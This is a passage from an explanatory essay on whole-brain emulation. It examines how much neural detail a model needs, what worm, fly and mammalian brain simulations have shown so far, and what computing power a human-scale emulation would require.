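The argument succeeds against a bare wiring diagram. It also has some force as a criticism of current practice, since Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models still leave out neuromodulation. But a modeller can add whatever the diagram lacks. The additions may be simple, and the argument doesn't show that the model would have to simulate molecules. Let *c* be the local concentration of a neuromodulator and *s*ᵢ the sensitivity of neuron *i*. A simple model could multiply the neuron's input by (1 + *s*ᵢ*c*). The concentration may be nearly the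 same over a large patch of tissue, so the model needs few values of *c*. The values of *s*ᵢ are harder to get, unless all cells of one type share the same value. Dalla Porta's region-level model already gives each area its own density of acetylcholine receptors.

The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung gave an earlier version of this reply in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American. He proposed that a person is their connectome plus a set of models of neuron types. The human brain probably has far fewer types than neurons, so researchers could model each type once, use the same models for everyone, and take only the connectome from the individual. This would not work for *C. elegans*, whose 300 or so neurons fall into about 100 types, so the details of its neurons may contain more information than their wiring.

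Seung saw signals outside synapses as the main threat to this scheme. If transmitter leaks from one synapse and reaches distant neurons through the narrow gaps between cells, a simple model of its spread may fail, and Seung thought we might then have to simulate atoms. That seems too pessimistic, because chemists predict diffusion from concentrations without tracking individual molecules, and Sandberg and Bostrom's scale has several levels between neurons and atoms.

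Gap junctions, a simpler omission, are channels that join two cells directly, so that current flows between them in proportion to their voltage difference. Simulating one takes a single extra term, the same as the one that links two segments of a dendrite. Finding them and measuring their strength is harder, since many wiring diagrams show only chemical synapses.

Genes also affect thinking through the chemistry of cells. Linssen and Koene give the example of COMT, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. A common variant is associated with better working memory. But an effect with a molecular cause doesn't necessarily have to be modeled at the molecular level. An emulation might only need to remove dopamine at the right rate, without simulating the gene or the enzyme.

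### Memory inside the cell

A harder problem would arise if neurons stored memories internally, in a form that could not be inferred from their connections or type. Mandelbaum's argument does not depend on this, but such storage would strengthen his conclusion, because each cell would then contain information specific to the person that a wiring diagram omits.

Two experiments are often cited in favour. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and their colleagues trained individual Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, in ferrets. They stimulated fibres leading to the cell and, after a fixed interval, triggered the signal that an unpleasant event would normally cause. The cell learned to pause its firing at about the right time. It did so even with its input fibres stimulated directly and nearby inhibition blocked, so activity elsewhere in the circuit can't easily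 explain the timing. In 2018 David Glanzman's group took RNA from sea slugs that electric shocks had made more sensitive and injected it into untrained slugs, which then reacted to touch for longer than slugs given RNA from unshocked animals.

The slug result provides little evidence about detailed memories. Sensitisation is a general increase in responsiveness, and an injection that spreads through an animal is unlikely to give particular cells specific information to store. The ferret result is more troubling because the cell seems to have kept a specific quantity, though a small one. An interval between 100 milliseconds and one second, correct to the nearest 10 milliseconds, is one of 91 values, or about 6.5 bits. A neuron with 5,000 synapses could hold over 20,000 bits in them, at the 4.7 bits per synapse that Bartol and his colleagues estimated.

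Even a few bits stored in each cell could matter to someone who wants to copy a particular person, since existing maps of synapses would not show them. A generic model is easier to build because it can learn its own intervals, and giving its cells that ability may take only one or two extra variables each.

### Many settings, one rhythm

So far each discovery has added to the list of details that might be needed, but work on the neurons that control the crab and lobster stomach suggests that many of these details need not have exact values. A small group of these neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern in which three kinds of cell fire in a fixed order. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit, combining neurons that had different ion channels with synapses of different strengths. About 2% of the versions, or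 roughly 450,000, produced a rhythm within the range that they had measured in real animals. These successful versions differed considerably. Some had a strong synapse where others had a weak one, and differences elsewhere in the circuit compensated for it.

Biologists call it degeneracy when different parts or settings give the same result. Degeneracy makes a species-generic emulation easier to build, because the builders have to find only one of the many settings that work. Errors in measuring an ion channel may not matter if fitting can correct for them by adjusting other settings.

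However, about 98% of the versions failed, and averaging successful ones can fail too. Suppose that a rhythm needs two conductances whose product is 4. The pairs (1, 4) and (4, 1) both work, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), fails because its product is 6.25. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues found the same problem with realistic model neurons in 2002. A model built from the average conductances of successful models did not behave like them. This could be a problem for Seung's plan to build one model per type. If modellers measure one channel in some cells and another channel in others, then combine the averages, the result may not resemble any real cell.

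Degeneracy, in which different settings produce the same activity, is mostly a problem for emulating an individual brain. Two circuits with the same rhythm may react differently to heat, a drug or a new experience, so researchers have to find the original's own settings among all those that fit. Recordings of normal activity cannot identify them, so Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to disturb circuits as well as record them. *Brain Modeling ToolKit* gives an extreme example, a network of 12,500 neurons built first from compartment models, then from point neurons, and finally as a few populations with no individual cells. After adjustment, all three versions produced a rhythm of about 20 cycles per second.

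The pyloric circuit is also an unusually easy case, because it only has to produce one rhythm. A cortical network that stores thousands of associations has to satisfy all of them at once, which rules out far more settings. Degeneracy probably helps most with the general properties of cells and least with the synapses that hold what a brain has learned.

### Choosing the detail by testing

The standard tests that Linssen and Koene favour for checking an emulation can also guide the choice of detail. A modeller decides what the emulation is for, chooses tests of how well it serves that purpose, and adds detail only while the improvement justifies the added complexity. For example, a modeller can simplify dendrites by merging segments step by step. The errors grow gradually, and no established rule sets how many segments are enough, so the answer depends on which errors the modeller is willing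 to accept.

Some of the tests measure activity, such as firing rates, the gaps between spikes, correlations among cells, repeated patterns and responses to stimulation. These tests can also expose faults in the software. For example, neurons may fire together when they should not if the simulation's time steps are too long. Other tests measure ability and behaviour, and many already exist for people. In the N-back task, a person watches a series of letters and responds whenever the current one matches the letter *N* places earlier. Standard tests also cover planning, language and motor skill, and a copy of a particular person could be asked about private memories. The aim is to match the original's scores, not to maximise them, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should have trouble reading.

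This approach suits the three goals well because each can have its own tests. A generic emulation might pass with standard cells and any settings that work, while an emulation of a particular person would also have to recall that person's childhood.

This approach is limited because a test can reveal only the faults it was designed to detect. A fish model without adenosine might pass every test in which the fish swims successfully and fail only when its effort is futile. A model with a slightly wrong learning rule might pass on its first day but drift over a year. Linssen and Koene accept that even a comprehensive set of tests is necessary but not sufficient, and there are no agreed passing scores. Small effects may also combine, so removing ten details together is risky even if removing each one alone seemed harmless.

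To find out how much detail they can leave out, researchers need a working model that includes that detail and a real brain to compare it with. They have no such model of the human brain, but the nervous systems of the worm, the fly and the larval zebrafish are small enough for them to try to build one.

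## What do simulated worms and flies show about the detail needed?

Small animals offer the best available test of how much detail a brain model needs. Researchers have mapped almost every neuron and chemical synapse in a few of them, so a modeller can start from the real wiring. Experimenters can also activate or silence chosen cells in the living animal and compare the effect with the model's prediction. If a model with crude neurons predicts a behaviour correctly, the details it leaves out are probably not essential to that behaviour. Failures are harder to interpret because the cause could be missing detail, badly chosen parameters or errors in the map.

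### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White and his colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, no simulation reproduces everything the worm does.

The best-known attempt to simulate a worm is OpenWorm, an international open-science project. In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) described its plan to combine biophysical models of neurons with a simulation of soft tissue moving through fluid. A later overview, also called *OpenWorm*, names the neural part c302 and the tissue simulation Sibernetic. The simulated body can crawl if it receives a suitable wave of muscle contractions. It has been much harder to make a model of the whole nervous system generate that wave and time it correctly.

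Kim and Shlizerman (2018) had a similar difficulty in *Dynamic Worm*. Their model converts neural activity into muscle forces and feeds the movement back to the neurons. The simulated worm crawled forwards and backwards and turned, but only when they stimulated precise combinations of sensory neurons and interneurons, which connect other neurons. The wiring could support these movements, but the modellers had to find the stimuli that produced them.

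BAAIWorm, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence introduced in 2024, got further with one behaviour, zigzagging towards food much as real worms do. It combines compartment models of 136 neurons with a soft body in a three-dimensional environment. But its builders supplemented the wiring data by adjusting the strengths of the connections until the correlations between neurons' activity matched those in recordings, and by fitting the link from motor neurons to muscles.

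A wiring diagram is not enough for a simulation, partly because it does not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. If a circuit has 20 connections of unknown sign, the same diagram fits 2²⁰ circuits, or about a million. Worm neurons also signal through chemicals that spread outside synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, cite this as one reason the worm's anatomy poorly predicts how activity spreads between its neurons. The fruit fly, which they modeled, has several hundred times as many neurons but has turned out to be easier to predict.

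### A fly brain made of point neurons

The model of Shiu and colleagues uses the FlyWire connectome, a wiring diagram of one female fly's brain that covers about 130,000 neurons and 50 million chemical synapses (*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*). Software can predict from electron microscope images which transmitter each neuron releases. The transmitter usually indicates whether the neuron excites or inhibits others, which the worm's diagram did not show.

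Shiu and colleagues represented 127,400 neurons as identical point neurons. Each has a voltage *v*, measured from its resting level, and an input *g*, both in millivolts. With time in milliseconds, they follow

20 d*v*/d*t* = *g* − *v*

5 d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

A neuron fires when *v* reaches 7 millivolts. After a short delay, its spike raises *g* in each target neuron by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the firing neuron is excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if the firing neuron is inhibitory. Because *g* fades while *v* is still rising, one synapse raises *v* by only about 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron therefore needs simultaneous input from roughly 160 excitatory synapses to fire. The modellers tuned only the 0.275-millivolt value and took the others from earlier work. The model has no dendrites, glia or neuromodulators.

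The researchers first activated the neurons that detect sugar and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube. With the sugar neurons firing 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every simulation that used the real wiring. When they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 simulations.

They then compared the model with living flies, using light to activate or silence particular cell types. The table gives some of the main comparisons.

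| Prediction | Cell types tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to sugar | 10 | 10 |
| Activating it extends the proboscis | 11 | 10 |
| Activating it does not extend the proboscis | 95 | 91 |
| The response to water needs it | 6 | 5 |
| The response to water does not need it | 5 | 4 |

In all, 91% of the model's 164 predictions agreed with experiments. This makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because 106 of the predictions came from the screen in the second and third rows, where most cell types had no effect. Predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106, or 87%, compared with 95% for the model. The model also missed 4 of the 14 cell types that did extend the proboscis. Without the screen, its accuracy was 84%.

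The model's less obvious predictions are more impressive. Researchers had suspected that a little-understood group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, attracts flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, but too weakly to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

The researchers also tested the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same neuron in this circuit, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would excite this neuron strongly, and recordings matched the prediction, although one would expect similar effects from the synapse counts alone. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's influence.

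Two of the failures point to specific omissions in the model. One cell type, Phantom, probably triggers proboscis extension by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which frees the cells that neuron was suppressing. The model can't reproduce this because all its neurons are silent at rest, so there is no inhibition to remove. Another cell type, Usnea, seems to rely on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out. Neither failure suggests that the model needs dendrites, though these tests mostly measured whether a cell responds, not exactly when it fires.

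### Training the values that nobody has measured

Shiu's team gave every neuron the same properties. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used a training algorithm to find the properties of each cell type. Their model covers the pathways that detect motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 columns that each view a different point. The wiring was fixed, and the algorithm could adjust only the resting voltage and response time of each cell type and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. This left it 734 numbers to find for a model with 1.5 million connections.

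The algorithm adjusted these numbers until a small additional network could use the model's activity to determine the direction and speed of motion in film clips. It used no recordings from flies. The researchers trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds to brightening or dimming, and the median prediction was correct for all of them. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion.

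When the researchers used random values instead of trained ones, the wiring was still enough for the model to predict responses to brightening and dimming well, but not the direction of motion that cells prefer.

Wiring and training together still did not fully determine how the simulated cells behaved. Real T4c cells respond most to upward motion. The simulated ones did too in some trained versions, but they preferred downward motion in others and had no preference in a third group. The upward and downward groups performed the task almost equally well, with average errors of 5.297 and 5.316. This is the same degeneracy as in the crab's stomach circuit, but here a single measurement resolves much of it. Once researchers know that T4c prefers upward motion, they can discard the versions that don't match, and the remaining ones also model two of T4c's main input cells correctly.

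### The demonstration by Eon Systems

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), claims much less and explains where each part of the simulation came from.

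The brain was Shiu's earlier model, and the body was NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints. When the body touched virtual food or dust, the software activated the matching sensory neurons. Activity then spread through the connectome to a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software translated their firing into instructions such as "turn" or "walk faster".

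The connectome therefore helped determine which action the fly took, but separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produced the leg movements. The team also chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron affected the body. They included Lappalainen's visual model but described its activity as "decorative", because it had little influence on behaviour. The simulated fly does not learn and has no hunger or other internal states.

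The 95% accuracy reported in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* matches the result of the earlier proboscis screen, so it is not evidence of how closely the embodied fly resembles a real one. Eon's account outlines the design, but according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the company had not published the details of how it built the fly. This made the demonstration hard to check.

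Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues soon showed why a check mattered. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly still walked. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model, said that a random network connected the way Eon's was might also produce a walking fly, according to The Transmitter. Shiu partly agreed with the critics, saying the result was not a full copy of a fly and that "embodied model" might be a better name.

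Realistic walking is poor evidence for a brain model when a trained controller moves the legs. A better test is to shuffle the model's wiring, leave everything else unchanged and check whether the behaviour disappears.

### Adding the nerve cord

FlyWire covers only the brain. Two newer connectomes, BANC (from a female) and MaleCNS (from a male), also include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, so modellers can follow signals to the motor neurons. The release of MaleCNS in 2026 inspired many amateur projects, including flies that appeared to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the projects with available code and found that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. Several relied on a flexible trained program that could have produced the behaviour without the connectome.

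In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the female connectome without training, using the values from Shiu's model. They tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, and seven met all the criteria they had set in advance. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input synapses.

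In one easily explained failure, the simulated signal did not pass from the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers escape, to the motor neurons for jumping. The giant fibre has only 13 chemical synapses onto these neurons. Gap junctions also join the cells in living flies, but the connectome does not record them. The signal got through once the researchers added a connection to represent the gap junctions.

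They then put the network in a virtual body and had it search for the sources of odours. It reached 95% of them, against 18% with rewired connections. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the system and found that a hand-written rule turned the fly towards the odour by slowing the legs on the side where it was stronger. The connectome contributed a single number, which determined whether and how strongly the fly was attracted to the odour, so the result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that the fly's wiring can navigate.

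In the rebuilt version, the fly with real wiring reached 22.8 of 32 sources on average. Without the rule it reached 1.9, no better than a random walk. When Muñoz Arias kept the rule but fixed the number at 1, real and shuffled wiring did about equally well (23.5 and 22.9 sources). The rebuild is not an exact copy, since its score didn't match the original's, but the explanation that the network evaluates the odour while the rule steers the fly is convincing.

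Muñoz Arias also ran both connectomes in simulated bodies to see what they could do without such help. Sugar made the fly extend its proboscis in all five runs with each connectome. Pushing a leg joint activated motor neurons that resisted the push, and this reflex persisted under 39 of 40 changes to the simulated muscles or motors. But neither connectome could hold the body upright, coordinate six walking legs or keep the fly stable in the air. The simulations might need accurate connection strengths, neuromodulation, gap junctions or a more realistic body to do these things, but the experiments don't show which.

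### How much of the wiring can a model blur?

These studies don't directly test region-level models. They mainly compare real wiring with shuffled or simplified wiring, rather than comparing a cell-level model of the fly brain with one that averages the cells in each region. *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes* describes a regional map of the fly brain that could be used for such a test. It has 49 areas and 1,950 connections, and an average area would contain about 2,600 of the neurons in Shiu's model.

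The proboscis screen suggests that averaging the activity of a region would lose information needed to predict behavior. All 106 cell types are in or near the same feeding region, but only 14 of them extended the proboscis when activated. If a model reduced this region to one excitatory and one inhibitory average, equal stimulation of any two excitatory types would have the same effect, so the model could not predict which of them makes the fly feed.

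Averaging at a finer level might work for some behaviours. Muñoz Arias shuffled connections among neurons of the same type, so that individual cells had different partners but each type still connected to the same other types. MN9 still responded to sugar. In the male connectome, it fired 51 to 54 times a second after shuffling, compared with 51 with the real wiring. But it almost stopped responding when Muñoz Arias shuffled how many synapses each connection had. The feeding circuit seems to depend on how strongly types connect, not on which individual cells do, so a model with one population for each type might reproduce it. But biologists distinguish more than 8,000 types in the fly's brain, so each population would have only about 15 neurons on average.

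The leg reflex needed more detail. Muñoz Arias shuffled neurons' partners within types, and in the clearest tests the reflex's strength with the real wiring fell outside the range found with shuffled wiring. Motion vision also needs more than a map of types. When Lappalainen and colleagues gave their model only the connections between types, it predicted neural activity poorly, even after training. A motion detector compares neighbouring points in the visual field, and a map of types does not show which input comes from which point.

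Lappalainen's team also tried simplifying the cells while keeping every connection. Treating the four kinds of T4 cell as one type, and the four kinds of T5 cell as another, did not make the predictions worse. But when they gave all excitatory cells one set of properties and all inhibitory cells another, the predictions were no better than with random properties. It seems that a model of motion detection can use simplified cells, but the cells must differ by more than whether they are excitatory or inhibitory.

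*Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) gives less support for detailed wiring. Park compressed the fly's brain into 512 groups of cell types and 1,000 Kenyon cells, which help flies learn about odours, then let simulated foragers evolve. Over the whole run, the real wiring had no detectable advantage over randomised wiring. But the randomised versions sent over 10% of their olfactory output straight to the neurons that command movement, compared with about 0.01% in the real wiring. This shortcut may have made foraging easier to evolve, so the result does not show that wiring is unimportant to a living fly.

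### The limits of the fly as a guide

Fly models do best when a fixed stimulus leads to an inborn response. They have hardly been tested on learning, where the case for simulating individual cells is strongest. Shiu's model has fixed connections, and so does Lappalainen's once training ends.

In a partial exception, Minnick and colleagues added a rule by which dopamine weakens certain synapses when an odour is present, and their simulated fly learned to turn away from an odour that had attracted it. But with wiring taken directly from the connectome, any odour activated 68% of the Kenyon cells, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies. The model could learn about individual odours only after the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

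*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) reports that a model of the same learning circuit learned successfully less often with the real wiring than with shuffled wiring when the activity of its cells had a realistic composition. It succeeded in only 1 of 120 combinations of parameters with the real wiring, compared with 34% and 28% for two kinds of shuffled wiring. Real flies do learn, so the paper treats this as a fault in the model.

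For inborn behaviour, the evidence favours leaving out most of the detail inside cells, such as dendrites, but keeping the cells and their connections. It is less clear how far this applies to people. As Mineault points out, wiring is very similar from fly to fly, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. A map of one fly can therefore predict the behaviour of others, but much of a map of one person would be true only of that person.

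Averaging may also do less harm in humans than in flies. In a fly, a single neuron on each side of the brain often does an important job, as in the antennal grooming circuit, and averaging that neuron with its neighbours would lose its signal. The human cortex has far more neurons and may use many similar ones for the same job, so averaging within such a group could be harmless.

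## How far have cell-by-cell simulations of mammalian brains got, and what would a human brain need?

Nobody has a complete synaptic connectome of any mammal's brain, so modellers have had to generate nearly all the connections between individual cells by rule. In this way they have simulated a whole mouse cortex with detailed neurons, and networks of simpler neurons as large as the human brain. These simulations are therefore better evidence of what computers can handle than of what a brain needs.

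### Blue Brain, IBM's cat and the Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to build compartment models of brain tissue, beginning with rats. In 2009 he predicted that a detailed model of a human brain was possible within ten years. The project ended in 2024. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its largest detailed model covers 36 cubic millimetres of the part of the rat cortex that handles touch, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

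The researchers had no synaptic connectome of this tissue, so they inferred one. They placed 60 types of cell at measured densities and gave each cell a branching shape based on reconstructed neurons. The software added a possible synapse wherever the branches of two cells came close enough, then removed synapses until their density matched experimental measurements. The wiring therefore depends mainly on closeness, although real connections may also depend on cell type and learning. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the method produces possible connectomes with realistic statistics, not the connectome of an actual animal.

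The model reproduced some real measurements, including spontaneous activity, responses to whisker movements and the effects of silencing chosen cells. But its builders recreated only five laboratory experiments, and they used two for calibration. They also filled gaps in the data on young rats with measurements from adult rats and mice. Because the model has so many adjustable parts, its agreement with a few experiments is weak evidence that the wiring is right.

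IBM preferred size to detail. In 2009 its researchers announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, with 1.6 billion point neurons and about 8.9 trillion synapses. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on a later simulator, it ran 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second that the average neuron fired. At five spikes per second, one second of activity would take nearly an hour. (The paper gives 0.887 trillion synapses, apparently through a slip in a power of ten. At 16 bytes each, 8.87 trillion synapses would fill 142 of the machine's 144 terabytes of memory.)

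Markram called IBM's announcement a hoax in an open letter. He objected that the neurons were points, without branches or realistic ion channels, and that the network was far from equivalent to a cat's brain. The second objection now looks stronger than the first, because a model made of point neurons later predicted much of a fly's feeding behaviour. That model used a measured connectome, which IBM did not have for the cat.

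In 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's proposal for the Human Brain Project, which was expected to cost about €1 billion over ten years. Its best-known aim was to simulate the human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening a boycott because they thought the plan was too narrow and badly managed. A mediation committee largely agreed with them. The project changed its leadership and moved towards shared data, brain atlases and computing tools. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, having produced the EBRAINS infrastructure but no working model of a human brain. Since the project gave up simulation as its central aim early on, its failure to build such a model is only weak evidence that one is impossible.

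### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

The most detailed simulation of a large part of a mammal's brain ran in 2025 on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. It had about 9 million neurons, each divided into hundreds of segments, and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions. It took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, which is fast for this level of detail. Bossard and colleagues report that a detailed model of a single area of rat cortex takes about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity, over 800 times slower than real time.

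The Allen Institute, which helped build the simulated cortex, notes that it was at rest. The simulation received no pictures or sounds, controlled no body and had no task to learn, so there was no behaviour to compare with a mouse's.

Two of the institute's databases supplied the biological data, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). The Cell Types Database records the shapes and electrical responses of individual neurons, and the Connectivity Atlas records how strongly regions project to one another. The modellers could base the cells and the connections between regions on these measurements, but neither database lists which neuron connects to which, so they had to infer nearly all of the 26 billion synapses.

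Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, said the run gave the team confidence that much larger models are achievable. That seems fair as a claim about computing, but biological accuracy will take longer to establish. The Allen Institute's earlier model of the mouse visual cortex had realistic firing rates, but a 2023 study found that the model produced the wrong pattern of electrical currents across the layers of the cortex. Researchers improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas. A model of a whole cortex would have to match many more such measurements.

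### Networks as large as a human brain

Simulations on a human scale use much simpler cells. Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai ran their *Digital Twin Brain* model with 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated the same number of neurons with twice as many synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. Researchers at Jülich in Germany have worked on software to run a network the size of the human cortex on the JUPITER supercomputer. The table compares four models for which more detail is available.

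| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Kind of neuron | Speed | What the modellers compared with real brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point | 578 times slower than real time | Resting firing rates; firing during a reflex eye movement |
| Fudan whole-brain model | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 65 to 119 times slower | fMRI signals; ratings of pictures |
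| One hemisphere of the cortex, by Pronold and colleagues | Millions | Billions | Point | About 94 times slower | Spiking statistics; resting fMRI correlations |
| CerebroSim, by Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Spiking | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second | Main results concern computing performance |

The hemisphere model is much smaller because it represents each area by a sample column of cortex. Bossard and colleagues say that simulating ten seconds of activity takes about 200 core-hours. On the machine's 768 cores, that is roughly 16 minutes, which gives the speed in the table.

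The most ambitious comparison with a human brain used the Fudan model. The model divides the brain into cubes 3 millimetres across. MRI gave the density of neurons in each cube, and diffusion imaging gave the probability of a connection between any two cubes. Its builders then adjusted the strength of the synapses until the simulated fMRI signal resembled a recording of someone judging pictures. The correlation was above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex. After further training, the model's predicted ratings of emotional pictures had a correlation of 0.655 with people's real ratings.

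These figures show that modellers can steer billions of point neurons towards a particular scan. But models with only 90 regions can also be tuned to match a person's scan, so the fit is little evidence that the extra neurons make the model better. The near-perfect match in the input regions is even weaker evidence, because the modellers supplied the signal there.

### Cellular models with regional data

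A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains about 44,000 of the Fudan model's cubes, with an average of nearly 2 million neurons in each. The imaging data don't show which of those neurons connect to each other, so the software assigns connections at random according to the measured probabilities. Although the model simulates individual cells, its information about a particular person is still regional.

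CerebroSim does not need to store its synapses. A computer generates "random" numbers from a fixed formula, so the same starting value always produces the same sequence. When a neuron fires, the program can use the formula to regenerate that neuron's list of targets, deliver the spike and discard the list. This saves a lot of memory, but it works only because the synapses contain no information beyond what comes from the brain scan, the wiring rules and the starting value. If synapses changed with experience, the program would have to store the changes.

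Running such a network twice with different starting values gives every neuron new partners but leaves the regional map unchanged. Neither run captures the cellular wiring of the person in the scanner. If the activity that matters stays the same in both runs, a region-level model might be able to predict it. If it changes, the modeller has no reason to think that either run matches that person.

Such networks are still useful for testing population equations, because modellers know every cell and synapse in them. Feng and colleagues want to use theirs to study brain disorders and possible treatments. That would require realistic regional wiring and cell responses, but the network wouldn't necessarily have to reproduce anyone's memories.

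### Computing power for a human brain

A model of 68 regions would run in real time on an ordinary laptop. In the model by Sacha and colleagues, evaluating the equations for each region takes about 232 operations. With 10,000 steps per simulated second and a few operations for each connection, the total is about 2.5 × 10⁸ operations per second.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computation and memory needed to simulate each neuron in a mouse brain. A point neuron takes about 0.3 million operations per second and 15 kilobytes of memory, and a neuron with five segments takes about 4 million operations per second and 30 kilobytes. The table scales these figures up to 86 billion neurons. Its last row instead scales up the Fugaku simulation, which Feng and colleagues report sustained about 7.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running it 32 times faster would have taken about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations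 per second. The row multiplies that by about 9,600, the ratio of neurons in a human brain to neurons in the simulation.

| Level of a human brain model | Operations per second | Memory | Data to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 regions | 2.5 × 10⁸ | Under 1 megabyte | Brain scans of a living person |
| Point neurons | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 petabytes | Every synapse, with its strength and sign; the type of each cell |
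| Neurons with five segments | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.6 petabytes | The same, plus the position of synapses on each cell |
| Neurons with hundreds of segments | About 2 × 10²¹ | More than 2.6 petabytes | The same, plus each cell's full shape and the distribution of its ion channels |

The estimates in the two middle rows are possible only if the program leaves each synapse alone except when a spike arrives. If the brain has 170 trillion synapses, a human neuron has about 2,000 on average. Updating all of them every tenth of a millisecond would take 20 million updates per second for each neuron, which is more than the 4 million operations allowed. For the whole brain, at eight operations per update, this would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

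An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second on calculations of this kind and has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Simulating the neurons with five segments would take about 5,000 H100s for the arithmetic, but over 32,000 to hold the 2.6 petabytes of data.

None of this includes long-term plasticity, so the emulation could not form lasting memories. Adding it would require several more numbers for each synapse. If that doubled the storage from 16 to 32 bytes per synapse, the total would be 5.4 petabytes, or 68,000 chips. Storing some numbers less precisely might reduce the total to 3.5 petabytes, or about 44,000 chips. Deleting most of the weakest synapses might bring the total near 1 petabyte, or 12,500 chips.

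A range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips for one real-time emulation is therefore reasonable, but most of that range assumes that modellers can safely delete weak synapses. An emulation of a generic human brain might recover from the deletions by learning, but an emulation of a particular person might lose memories, since nobody knows whether weak synapses matter. The range also assumes very efficient software. The Fudan model used 14,012 older chips and ran at least 65 times slower than real time, with less than a third as many synapses.

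Existing hardware could meet even the larger figures. The AI company xAI already had a cluster of 100,000 H100s when Zanichelli and his co-authors made their comparison. They also mention a newer chip with 288 gigabytes of memory, and about 12,000 of those could hold 3.5 petabytes. Only the most detailed row of the table is far beyond current machines, since it requires nearly a thousand times LineShine's peak speed.

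### Why faster processors would not help much

The largest simulations use only a small fraction of their machines' peak computing speed. CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on processors with a combined peak of 2.2 × 10¹⁸, or about 1%. The mouse cortex simulation used about 2% of Fugaku's peak. Processors spend much of their time waiting for data because a single spike may have to reach thousands of neurons scattered across the machine.

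These messages average 357 bytes in CerebroSim, but the network works efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. Sent individually, the messages would use only about 4% of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues therefore bundle messages going in the same direction. In their model, a spike takes an average of about 76 steps to travel along a nerve fibre, so the program can also send a message early, while it calculates other things, as long as the spike takes effect at the right step.

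Memory is the other bottleneck. At 16 bytes each, 100 trillion synapses would take 1.6 petabytes, but the fast memory on the computers that ran CerebroSim totals 1.2 petabytes. The Fudan team's chips had 224 terabytes in total, less than 5 bytes for each of the model's synapses.

Supercomputers' speed has grown faster than their memory for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, with Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004. El Capitan is about 42,000 times faster but has only 540 times as much memory. Its 5.4 petabytes would be just enough for 170 trillion synapses at 32 bytes each, with no memory left for the neurons.

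Better engineering can ease these limits, and a laboratory with enough money could buy more chips, but the simulation would still lack data on wiring that nobody has measured.

### The best-mapped piece of mammalian cortex

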